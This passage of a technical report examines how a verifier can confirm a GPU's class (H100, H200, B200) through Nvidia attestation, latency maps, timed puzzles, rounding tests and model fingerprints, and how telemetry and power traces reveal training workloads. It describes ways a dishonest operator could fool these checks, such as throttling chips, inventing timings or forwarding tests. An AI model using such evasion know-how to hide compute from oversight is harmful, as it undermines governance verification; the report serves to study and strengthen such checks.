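The repair also shows that the measurements cover part of the chip's physical configuration as well as its firmware. In principle, this could help distinguish an H100 from an H20, since products that share a die differ in which parts of it work and in the memory attached. But the verifier receives only hashes, and Nvidia's reference files give them generic names such as Measurement_0 and Measurement_1. If record 30 doesn't match, the verifier can't tell from the file whether the cause is a memory repair, a different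 product or altered firmware. The cgpu-attest toolkit describes some of the H100's and H200's records, but the descriptions are not Nvidia's own.

Verification can also fail for reasons unrelated to the chip. Nvidia lists error codes for a missing reference file, an unauthorised request for one and an internal fault in the service that supplies them. Intel warns that it can't issue a token if it relies on Nvidia's remote service and that service is unavailable, and that a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. A separate error code covers evidence that passes Nvidia's checks but breaks a rule set by the relying party. A genuine B200 found under an H100 licence should produce this code.

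The verifier should record the result for class separately from the result for firmware. If the signature, certificates, nonce and hardware model are all correct and only the measurements differ, the mismatch alone is poor evidence that the chip belongs to another class. The result still isn't a full pass, because the verifier can't rule out tampering. A sensible rule would give the operator a fixed time to update the driver and repeat the check, and the parties should agree on it before the first failure.

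### Chips that give no report

The procedure works only on certain equipment. Nvidia requires a version of the GPU that supports confidential computing, and its current toolkit is designed for GPUs connected to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's main processor encrypts. That processor must support a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so an operator with H100s in older servers may have no way to produce a report. In one version of Intel's client software, a single unsupported GPU causes an error when the software tries to collect evidence, even if the server's other GPUs are supported.

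Confidential-computing mode also slows some work down. Nvidia tested a large language model on B300s and found that turning the mode on reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Nertney says encrypted transfers between the processor and an H100 are limited to about 4 gigabytes per second, so jobs that move a lot of data in and out of the GPU slow down more.

An operator that doesn't otherwise need the mode might not have to run the whole job in it. A chip's class doesn't change, so the operator could in principle turn the mode on for the check, reset the GPU and then run the job normally. The report would still show that the chip was an H100, but it would no longer link that chip to the job.

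A missing report is ambiguous because an operator with old servers and an operator hiding B200s can both say that attestation is not available. If the agreement accepts that excuse, a dishonest operator has an incentive to make attestation unavailable. The parties need to decide in advance whether a missing report counts as a failure or the operator may offer another kind of evidence.

This procedure doesn't cover other companies' accelerators. AMD sells chips to independent operators, as Nvidia does, and could vouch for them in the same way, but cgpu-attest lists AMD support only as planned. Google Cloud's token documentation has fields for the H100 GPU but none for Google's own accelerators, called TPUs. TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are also harder to verify because they run largely in data centres belonging to the companies that designed them. When Google or Amazon is the operator,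 the company vouching for the chip would also be the one making the claim.

### Trust in Nvidia's keys

A verifier checking an Nvidia accelerator relies more on Nvidia's certificates than on the chip itself. Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia provisioning authority signs the device identity certificates. Anyone who controlled that authority's key could certify a key held in ordinary software, then use that software key to sign reports for H100s that don't exist.

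Nvidia can also make genuine chips fail verification, because it decides which certificates to revoke and which reference files to supply. It needs the power to revoke certificates to deal with stolen keys. In Intel's sample token, the chip's certificates don't expire until the year 9999, so a compromised key would remain valid unless Nvidia revoked its certificate.

Researchers have published physical attacks that extract signing keys from server hardware, and anyone who obtains such a key can sign false reports until the manufacturer finds out and revokes it. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package and probing the chip, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy it. Each extracted key would provide one false identity, so an operator would need 1,024 keys to fake a cluster of 1,024 different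 H100s, provided the verifier can tell the chips apart.

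## Measuring the class without a vendor key

A verifier that can't get a signed report, or doesn't want to rely on one, can have the chip run a test program and infer its class from the results, without a key from Nvidia. Chips of different classes differ in calculation speed, memory access time and sometimes how they round numbers.

Measuring the chip class without a vendor key is worth doing when the operator's servers can't produce attestation reports, as with H100s in older machines. It can also check a signed report, for instance when a treaty partner doesn't trust Nvidia or its keys. If the chip can attest and the relying party trusts Nvidia, the signed report is stronger evidence.

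### Speed tests work in one direction

Arithmetic speed is the simplest property to measure. *EmuGEMM* (2026), a study of matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips, gives peak speeds for 8-bit integer arithmetic that match the rated speeds of the H100 SXM and B200. A chip that sustains 3,000 trillion of these operations per second can't be an H100, because that is about one and a half times an H100's peak.

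A slower result is ambiguous because an operator can slow a B200 by lowering its clock speed or adding pauses to the program. Memory tests have the same limitation. An H100 with 80 GB of memory can't hold 120 GB of random data, but a B200 can easily behave as if it had only 80 GB.

Tests of speed and capacity therefore suit a relying party enforcing a minimum, such as a customer who has paid for B200s. Under a licence that allows H100s but forbids B200s, a dishonest operator can pass these tests by limiting a B200's performance to that of an H100. The verifier then needs to measure something that a stronger chip can't easily imitate.

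### Mapping delays inside the chip

One property that might reveal a chip's class is its internal layout. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) infer this layout by measuring how long each part of a GPU takes to read from each part of its memory. Their program needs no administrator rights, so a customer can run it on a rented chip.

An Nvidia GPU contains dozens of processor units called streaming multiprocessors. The program places one task on each unit and reads the unit's physical number. It then times the units one at a time as each performs a chain of memory reads. Every read depends on the one before, so the chip cannot overlap them to hide the delay.

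To find the class, Alpay and Alpay fill most of the GPU's memory with a buffer and time reads from 64 evenly spaced targets in it. The reads bypass the chip's caches, small stores of recently used data that would return the data sooner. The delays, in clock cycles, form a latency matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each memory region.

They then treat the matrix as a graph, a network of weighted links, and use the graph's Fiedler vector to divide the units into two groups. The Fiedler vector is the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that encodes the link weights, and it has one number for each unit. The technique usually puts units with positive numbers in one group and units with negative numbers in the other, which tends to cut the graph where its links are weakest.

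The technique produces two groups even if the hardware has no real division, so Alpay and Alpay also calculate the correlation between the groups' delays across the memory regions. A value near −1 means that the regions one group reaches quickly are the ones the other reaches slowly. A value near zero suggests that the division is meaningless.

| | V100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Volta | Hopper | Blackwell |
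| Processor units | 80 | 132 | 148 |
| Split | none | 66/66 | 74/74 |
| Correlation between groups | 0.00 | −0.95 | −0.76 |
| Extra delay across the split | none | 31 cycles | 30 cycles |

On the B200, the split matches the package's two dies. A read takes 278 cycles on average if the data is on the same die and 308 if it is on the other, a difference of 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. The H200 has only one die, but its second-level cache has two halves, and crossing between them causes a similar delay.

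A verifier can distinguish Hopper from Blackwell by the number of units and, less directly, by the correlation, but not by the existence of a split or the size of the delay. An operator could leave 16 of a B200's units out of the test to match the H200's count, so the count alone is weak evidence if the operator is dishonest.

Alpay and Alpay also tested whether such measurements remain stable while the chip is busy. They ran an RTX 5090, a Blackwell chip for desktop computers, at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots, about one a minute. The median variation in a unit's delay was 0.09 cycles, and every snapshot correlated with the first at more than 0.9997. They conclude that the B200's 30-cycle delay is 342 times the noise. They measured that noise on the RTX 5090 rather than the B200, but a 30-cycle difference would still be clear if the B200 were many times noisier.

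### Weaknesses of the map

The study used five rented chips, one of each model, and none was an H100. The SXM version of the H100 has the same die and the same number of active units as the H200, so its map would probably look like the H200's. If so, the test could help separate an H100 from a B200 but not from an H200. The study also tested only one H200 and one B200, so it can't show how much the correlation varies among chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay had the B200 only briefly and say that a confidence interval for its split would need a longer series of measurements.

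The results also reach the verifier through a machine that the operator controls. A 15.5-nanosecond delay is far too small to observe across a network, so the verifier has to accept timings from the chip's own clock. An operator with B200s could instead send a fake 132-row table of delays. Alpay and Alpay set out to guard against a provider that substitutes one chip for another, but they limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts.

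The certificate doesn't prove that the program ran on the named chip. It contains hashes of the program, its settings, a summary of the measurements and the raw data, along with details of the device and the rule for judging the result. A verifier without a GPU can apply the rule to the summary and check the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the record since its creation. But an operator could invent the measurements and then hash them, and all the hashes would match.

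The certificate, as the paper defines it, also has no nonce. The paper argues that a substitute chip would fail because its map would differ from the one recorded earlier for the genuine chip. This is true if the substitute has to take the measurements, but an operator that kept a copy of the earlier map could add a little noise and send it again.

### Puzzles against the clock

To avoid relying on the chip's clock, the verifier can set the chip a problem, time the reply with its own clock and check the answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) built four such tests to find out whether a GPU is busy with other work. The tests also give some information about the GPU's class.

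| Test | What the GPU does | What it mainly measures | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Tries inputs until a memory-intensive hash falls below a target | Parallel calculation and memory | T4 |
| Repeated squaring | Squares a large number about a million times, using each result for the next step | Sequential speed | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices until a hash of the result falls below a target | Matrix units | H100 |
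| Memory residency | Answers a question that requires 60 GB of stored data | Whether the data is in the GPU's own memory | H100 |

The T4 is an older and much smaller Nvidia GPU. In the first three tests, language models running on the same chip slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. Repeated squaring is the least promising test of class because sequential speed depends heavily on clock speed, which has risen slowly. Alpay and Alpay recorded clock speeds of 1.53 GHz for the 2017 V100 and 1.97 GHz for the B200.

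The matrix puzzle is more useful because newer classes differ most in matrix arithmetic. Multiplying two 32,768 by 32,768 matrices, the size used in the H100 experiment, in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 71 milliseconds at an H100's peak speed and 31 milliseconds at a B200's.

The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes this comparison at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, and a wrong answer passes all five at most about 3% of the time. The five rounds together need about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication. They note that rounding can make a correct answer fail an exact comparison, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance or set the problem in whole-number arithmetic.

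The time to solve a puzzle depends partly on luck, because the GPU keeps trying new matrices until one succeeds, so the verifier has to time several puzzles. Suppose a customer wants to confirm that a GPU is a B200, and each class solves puzzles at a rate proportional to its peak speed. The verifier could set a time limit for 20 puzzles that a genuine B200 would meet 95% of the time. By the formula that Monfared and colleagues give for the total time, an H100 would meet that limit about 3% of the time. This ignores network delays, which would matter less if the verifier made each puzzle longer.

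For the memory test, the verifier loads 60 GB of random data into the GPU's memory. It sends a nonce at an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, and the GPU must hash the nonce together with the stored data. In 550 measurements on an H100, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model running on the same chip displaced some of the data and caused a visible delay.

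A larger version of this test could help the customer who paid for H200s. If the test used 120 GB of data, an H100 would have to keep some of it outside the GPU and would answer late. The matrix puzzle would distinguish the H20, which is slower. Together, these tests could tell the three products apart, which Nvidia's token probably can't do.

Monfared and colleagues did not test any of this. Their experiments include no B200. They report no false-positive or false-negative rates and leave the time limits for particular hardware to future work. They also accept that an operator could pass the problem to another GPU of the same model, so a verifier that needs to count 1,024 different chips would have to challenge all of them at once.

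### Rounding in the matrix units

Computers round most of the numbers they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic using 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the first two gives zero, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer starts by adding −65,504 and 1, it rounds the sum back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives zero.

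A GPU's matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply pairs of numbers and add many of the products at once. Nvidia's programming manual leaves the order of addition and the rounding unspecified, according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025). In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out these details for 11 GPUs by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. They then wrote software models of the units and refined them until they matched the hardware on millions of random inputs.

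Before adding a group of products, the unit lines them up with the largest one and cuts off the digits that don't fit. The number of digits it keeps after the binary point depends on the chip and the input format.

| | A100 | H100 and H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit inputs: products added together | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 16-bit inputs: digits kept after the point | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| 8-bit inputs: products added together | not supported | 32 | 32 |
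| 8-bit inputs: digits kept after the point | not supported | 13 | 25 |

The H100, H200 and B200 behave identically with 16-bit inputs and in Nvidia's 19-bit format. A test that used only these formats could distinguish all three from an A100 but not from each other.

A short calculation with 8-bit inputs can distinguish Hopper from Blackwell. Suppose the unit adds 1, 2⁻¹⁴ and 2⁻¹⁴. An H100 keeps 13 binary digits after the point, so it discards both small numbers and returns 1. A B200 keeps them and returns 1 + 2⁻¹³.

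The test program has to use instructions that reach the chip's 8-bit units. Khattak and Mikaitis found that Hopper and the B200 both accept an older instruction for 8-bit matrices, but convert the numbers to 16-bit and use their 16-bit units, so the results are the same on both. Reaching the 8-bit units requires a different instruction on each. The B200 doesn't support the Hopper instruction, so a program that contains it won't run there unless the operator rewrites it.

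A dishonest operator could also calculate the expected answers in software. Khattak and Mikaitis published models that do this for the H100 and B200. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced the results of Hopper and two other generations on an ordinary processor, for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Their software is meant for auditors who want to repeat a GPU's calculations, but an operator could use it to make a B200 system return an H100's answers.

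Such imitation is slow, so the verifier could combine the rounding test with a time limit. It would request a very large 8-bit matrix multiplication with Hopper's rounding, allow only slightly more time than an H100 needs at full speed, and check a few randomly chosen entries against a software model. A B200's 8-bit units round differently, so it would probably have to imitate Hopper on its general-purpose cores. Badash and colleagues say that matrix units are at least ten times faster than those cores for some calculations, so the B200 would probably miss the time limit. Unlike an ordinary speed test, this could catch an operator passing off the stronger chip as an H100. None of these studies has tried it, and an operator might find a faster way to imitate the rounding.

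Monfared and colleagues propose a related method in which the GPU would run a fixed series of calculations, hash the pattern of rounding errors and use the hash to scramble the data stored for the memory test. A GPU of another model would produce a wrong answer or take longer. They report no results on how well this distinguishes classes of chip.

### Identifying a chip from a model's answers

Small differences in arithmetic between chips can affect what an AI model outputs, so a customer who can only send questions to a model may still be able to infer which chip it runs on. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues ran language models on known hardware and trained a classifier on the numerical scores the models assigned to possible next words.

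In one experiment, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software, and was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In another, it distinguished among systems that used H100s, two other Nvidia GPUs or AMD's MI300X, with an average accuracy of 97.3%. But the systems used different numbers of chips, and some divided the model among them differently, so the classifier may partly have recognised these arrangements rather than the GPUs themselves.

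The classifier also depended on prior knowledge of the language model. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to recognise number formats on some language models and tested it on others, its average accuracy was between 22.7% and 60.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their methods could not distinguish between two older GPUs with the same compute capability, Nvidia's code for a chip's set of features. The H100 and H200 also share a compute capability. Results changed with the number of requests the system processed together, and an operator could hide the pattern by adding noise to the scores.

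Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, needed only the text of the replies. They used questions on which a model was nearly undecided, so that a tiny numerical difference could change its answer from yes to no. They tested three small language models on 30 systems with Nvidia H100s, A100s or the smaller L4s.

When the models always chose the most likely next word, the method identified the GPU every time, using as few as 113 questions for all parts of the system. Most chat services add some randomness. As randomness increased, average accuracy for the GPU fell to 78%, 59% and then 58%, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Wimbauer and colleagues describe the task as matching replies to known systems, and the classifier had already seen the tested systems in training, so the perfect score doesn't show how the method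 would perform on unfamiliar software.

Neither study included a B200. Methods that can tell an H100 from an A100 may not be able to tell an H100 from a B200, because the H100's matrix units round 16-bit calculations differently from the A100's but the same way as the B200's. Any difference between an H100 and a B200 in 16-bit work would have to come from something other than rounding in the matrix units, such as software that divides the calculation differently on each chip, and the operator can change that software.

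These methods are also a poor fit for the 1,024-chip case, since the verifier would have to know the operator's model and query it. The operator could run a public model for the test instead, but the outputs would be evidence only about the chips that ran that model.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists what the experiments have separated, which is often less than a method might achieve.

| Method | Separated in experiments | Time needed | Access needed | Resistance to imitation |
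|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency map | V100, H200 and B200, one chip of each | About 2.5 seconds per map on a B200 | Run a program and receive its timings | Low, because the operator can invent the timings |
| Matrix puzzle | No classes, tested only on H100s | Well under a second per multiplication, with many needed | Run a program and time the reply | High against a slower chip, low against a faster one |
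| Memory residency | GPU memory from server memory on an H100 | A random wait of up to two minutes, then the reply | Reserve much of the GPU's memory | High against a chip with too little memory, low against one with more |
| 8-bit rounding | Hopper from Blackwell | A few short calculations | Run a program with low-level instructions | Low without a time limit, untested with one |
| Model outputs | H100 from A100 and L4 | At least 113 questions, and many more with randomness | Question a known model and own similar systems for comparison | Low, because noise can hide the pattern |

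The matrix puzzle is the best choice for the customer who paid for B200s, and a memory test would be a useful addition. The timed rounding test is the most promising option for the H100 licence, but someone first has to show that a B200 can't pass it.

In every case, the operator could forward the test to a genuine chip of the claimed class and return that chip's answers, just as it could forward a request for a signed report. A time limit makes this harder only if forwarding adds a detectable delay. If the genuine chip is in the next room, the delay may be less than a millisecond.

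### The cost to the operator

A test with made-up data doesn't need the operator's model, data or code, but it takes time and memory from the job. The latency map needs a buffer that fills most of the GPU's memory, so a large job would have to move its data out first. The memory test reserves 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB while the checks run. Monfared and colleagues found that this test hardly slowed a language model that fitted in the remaining memory, whereas the tests that ran continuously slowed the model noticeably.

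Chips in a large training job regularly wait for one another, so testing them all at once delays the job less than testing them one at a time. In a job with 1,024 chips, a 2.5-second test run on all of them together would delay the job by 2.5 seconds, plus the time to move data out and back. Testing them one at a time while the rest waited would delay it by about 43 minutes.

The operator may be more concerned about what the verifier keeps. Alpay and Alpay want the latency map to identify an individual chip as well as its class. Their program distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model differ. If H100s do have distinct and stable maps, a verifier that stored the maps could recognise the same chip in a later job, and the operator couldn't change the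 chip's map as it could a password. The rounding test avoids this problem because every working H100 should give the same answer.

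## What the evidence reveals about the workload

Anyone who collects an operator's Nvidia attestation tokens over time can estimate how many chips the operator has, how it arranges them and when its jobs start, although no field in a token names an AI model. Telemetry is more revealing. It can show whether a chip is training a model (adjusting its parameters) or running inference (using a finished model to produce answers).

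### What one token contains

To confirm that a chip is an H100, the relying party needs the hardware model, the nonce and the results showing that the report is genuine. The token also contains details that have little to do with the chip's class.

The most sensitive field is the `ueid`, the chip's unique number, which lets an observer link all tokens from the same chip. In an early version of its token format, Nvidia also included the GPU's UUID, a second identifier that ordinary management software prints. An observer who obtained one of the operator's equipment lists could use the UUID to match tokens to named servers.

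The driver and VBIOS versions show how the operator maintains its machines. Servers that change version on the same night are probably under the same management, and an old version may mean the operator hasn't installed a security fix. The early format could also list every measurement that failed to match, with its value. A chip with repaired memory might stand out in that list even if someone had removed its identifiers.

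An optional field lists the connections between each GPU and the NVSwitches, the chips that carry data among the GPUs in a server or rack. Nvidia describes these values as unique but doesn't explain how to interpret them. If they show which GPUs share a switch, an observer could work out which GPUs are in the same server or rack.

A shared nonce can also indicate how GPUs are grouped. All the GPUs in Intel's sample token have the same nonce because a single request covered them. One version of Intel's client software automatically gathers evidence from all of a system's supported GPUs, so a request covering eight chips probably came from one eight-GPU server. A request covering two may mean the operator has divided a server between users.

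Intel prefers customers to check the server's main processor together with its GPUs, which adds measurements of the confidential virtual machine to the combined token. These measurements are hashes, so two jobs that start from the same software image are likely to share some of them, and an observer could recognise a publicly available image by hashing a copy. They come closer to identifying the job's software than anything in the GPU's part of the token, and a claim about chip class doesn't need them.

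A relying party that receives only a pass or fail learns none of this, but the verifier does. Nvidia may too, even if another company's verifier examines the evidence, because that verifier still checks certificate status with Nvidia. The query normally has to identify the certificate, so Nvidia could learn which chip someone is checking and when. Intel strongly recommends that customers supply an access key for Nvidia's service, which could let Nvidia link the requests to a customer's account.

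### A week of invented records

Any service that receives requests can record when they arrive. Suppose the operator of the 1,024-chip job requests attestation whenever a job starts or restarts, and someone at the verifier keeps all the tokens for a week.

| Time | Requests | GPUs | Match with earlier records | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | 128 | 1,024 | All new | 550.127.05 |
| Wednesday 03:12 | 128 | 1,024 | 1,016 from Monday, 8 new | 550.127.05 |
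| Thursday 14:30 | 32 | 256 | All new | 590.48.01 |
| Friday 11:05 | 8 | 64 | 8 from Monday that were missing on Wednesday, 56 new | 590.48.01 |
| Sunday 18:00 | 64 | 512 | All from Wednesday | 550.127.05 |

Monday's records show a large job starting on 128 eight-GPU servers. Early on Wednesday almost the same chips appear again, with one server replaced. The most likely explanation is that a server failed about 42 hours into the job and the operator restarted the job without it. On Friday the missing server appears among machines with a newer driver, which suggests that the operator repaired it and moved it to a second cluster. By Sunday evening half of the original chips are starting another job, so the large job had probably ended.

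The records contain 1,344 different chips, so the operator has at least 320 more than the job uses. The records also put an upper limit on the job's total computing. The job lasted at most 153 hours, so it used no more than about 157,000 chip-hours. If it trained a model in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the H100's peak speed, it performed at most about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, which gives a competitor a rough idea of the model's scale.

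Some of these inferences could be wrong. An operator might also attest its chips after a reboot or a driver update, and it might run several small jobs on chips it checked together. The records don't show whether the large job was training. The minimum fleet size is more certain, because it depends only on counting identifiers.

### What telemetry adds

Telemetry can settle the question that the tokens leave open. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide without slowing the work: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, including the H100, H200 and B200.

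Rahman and Tajdari's classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy in 30-second windows, and did almost as well in five-second ones. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. Each time they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that model, its accuracy on undisguised work was over 99%.

The classifier separates training from inference by how the readings of power, memory and clock speed rise and fall, not by their absolute levels. Class verification needs the absolute levels instead. A single high reading of memory in use can rule out an H100, so the operator doesn't have to disclose the pattern of readings that would identify its workload.

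Even a single reading can reveal something about the model. In 16-bit arithmetic each parameter takes two bytes, so a GPU with 20 GB of memory in use can't be holding more than 10 billion parameters. The true number may be much smaller, because software often reserves memory in advance. Traffic between GPUs is another clue. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several GPUs harder to disguise than training on one, since the chips have to exchange results regularly. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the training under each of the four multi-GPU disguises they tried.

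Rahman and Tajdari describe this telemetry as privacy-preserving because it contains no model weights, training data or settings. That description is reasonable if the regulator is entitled to know whether a chip is training, but the relying party in the 1,024-chip case is not entitled to know this.

### Reading the work from a power cable

An observer with access to the power supply can learn much of this without the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that detects changes in current, around the supply cable of one H200 NVL. The equipment took 199,808 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of work in 62 runs.

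All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. Kimpson treated three activities as permitted: sitting idle, reading prompts (called prefill) and generating tokens (called decode). The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The recordings also included non-AI programs.

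Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work. For each five-second window, the detector calculates 25 features that describe the shape of the signal regardless of its strength, and it flags any window that looks unlike the permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows. When used as a continuous monitor, it found all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

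The signal also differs between kinds of inference. When Kimpson left prefill out of the detector's examples, the detector flagged every prefill window as unfamiliar. Someone measuring the current drawn by a chat service's GPUs might therefore see how the balance between reading prompts and writing answers changes during the day.

These results come from one GPU and one small model. The test day included less than half an hour of decode, so the real rate of false alarms during inference could be as high as six an hour. An alarm means only that the work was unlike the examples. The detector also flagged non-AI programs and a training run that never changed the model because it discarded all its updates.

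*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) had already tested a wider range of models on the same type of GPU. The study measured the GPU's current about 10 million times a second while it ran 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. From five seconds of readings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current at each step, which occurs because memory speed limits the GPU while it updates the model's parameters.

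Their classifier only had to recognise the type of work, but other physical measurements have revealed more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered a model's architecture and weights from signals such as electromagnetic emissions. They also cite research on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts were active. These results don't show that an ordinary power meter could recover the same information.

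An observer who has no recordings from the operator's own chips may misread the signal. Kimpson built two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data and tried them on the new recordings. One labelled all of the prefill as training, and the other completely missed one of the runs that combined training with inference. The signal can also change from day to day. Compared with a short recording of decode from one day, 29% of the same work on other days looked unfamiliar.

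### When the inspector's evidence is a leak

The studies of electrical current are meant to help an inspector check what an operator has declared. If an agreement permits inference and forbids training, the inspector needs a signal that separates the two. For the 1,024-chip job, the relying party needs to know only that the chips are H100s. If it accepted current traces as evidence, it could also see when each chip was training, to within a few seconds. None of these studies tested whether current can distinguish chip classes, so the operator might reveal its training times and still not prove that the chips are H100s.

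Making the verifier's check secure exposes more of the operator's work. The operator can weaken Kimpson's detector by secretly training while the verifier records the permitted work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one disguised run entirely. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, which should cover every type of work the operator declares and span several sessions. A verifier checking only chip class has no reason to collect these recordings.

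An operator could try to disguise its activity from a curious verifier, but the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. An honest operator that wanted to hide its schedule would face a similar slowdown.

### Training seen from the building's power supply

A power meter outside the server room may be enough to detect a large training job. In each step of such a job, the GPUs calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle typically takes about a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle as its speed changes. In their simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

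The rhythm is also a clue to the model's size. Kimpson and colleagues note that the rhythm depends on the model, the amount of data in each step, the hardware and how the operator divides the work. Suppose an observer sees 1,024 H100s take one second per step and guesses that they run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Each step then takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step is about 7 × 10¹⁶. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the model has about 17 billion parameters. The observer has to guess the number of tokens, so this estimate could be several times too high or too low.

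The evidence for detection at this level is weaker than for a single GPU, because the data centre was only simulated. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and haven't compared it with a real facility. Other workloads that repeat regularly could also trigger the detector, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the pattern.

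### How sampling rate changes the leak

An attestation report gives the chip's class at one moment and contains no history of the chip's activity. Repeated measurements build up a history, and more frequent measurements show finer detail.

| Measurement | What it can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class, read once | The class, and that the chip answered at that moment | Follows from the contents of the report |
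| Power, averaged over each hour | Busy and idle hours, and roughly when large jobs start and end | Follows from the gap between idle and full power |
| Nine types of telemetry, once a second | Whether a GPU is training | 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models |
| A building's power, at least twice a second | Whether a large job is training, and how long each step takes | At least 96% detection in simulation |
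| One GPU's current, every millisecond | Probably the stages within a training step | The stages differ most below 200 cycles a second, but the studies above didn't test this rate |
| One GPU's current, 38,000 or more times a second | Whether the work is training, inference or neither, from a five-second recording | 92% to 97% accuracy on one GPU |

Gargiulo and Kulp found that reducing their sampling rate from 9.8 million to 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Almost all the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so a cheaper, slower instrument reveals nearly as much about the workload.

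Averaging removes more. If a meter averages over τ seconds, a swing in power that repeats f times a second shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a training job's power draw rises and falls once a second, half-second averages keep 64% of the swing, but one-second averages remove it. In hourly averages, less than one part in 11,000 can remain. If all 1,024 H100s drew 700 watts and dropped by 30% in every step, the cluster's power would swing by about 215 kilowatts, of which hourly averages would show no more than a few tens of watts. In the simulated data centre, the detection rate fell from 94% with half-second averages to 32% with one-second averages.

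Taking readings less often without averaging them gives less protection. A meter that takes two instant readings a second is too slow to follow a cycle that repeats 1.3 times a second, but the cycle still appears in the data as a slower one. Kimpson and colleagues' detector still worked at two readings a second because it could find these false slow cycles. Its detection rate fell to 33% at one reading a second, and it did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

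Even one reading a second from individual GPUs is too many to keep the workload hidden. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked at that rate, probably because it had nine signals from each GPU and could use changes that last many seconds, such as memory filling up.

Hourly power averages show when chips are busy but are a poor guide to how much they calculate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how much hidden computing an operator could run before its total energy use looked suspicious. On Nvidia A100s, the upper limit was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. The limits are loose because the energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls.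 They tighten when the verifier has other information. Under the strictest set of extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, the upper limit fell to 0.059 times capacity. An energy record that reveals little about the workload by itself can therefore reveal much more when combined with other records.

### What confidential-computing mode hides

Confidential-computing mode closes some of these channels by encrypting transfers between the server's main processor and the GPU, which the host software could otherwise read (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025).

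Nvidia also disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode. These counters record events inside the chip, and developers use them to find out why a program is slow. According to *NVBleed* (2025), earlier research showed that such counters can leak information about other programs. One counter gives the number of bytes a GPU has received over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. That number could help an observer work out how the operator has divided a model among its chips. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method called WAVE that used 24 counters to identify types of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Collecting that much detail increased the running time by at least 1,200%, so a verifier could hardly do it unnoticed.

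The nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's study come from Nvidia's management software and don't require these counters, so disabling the counters may not hide power, temperature or memory use.

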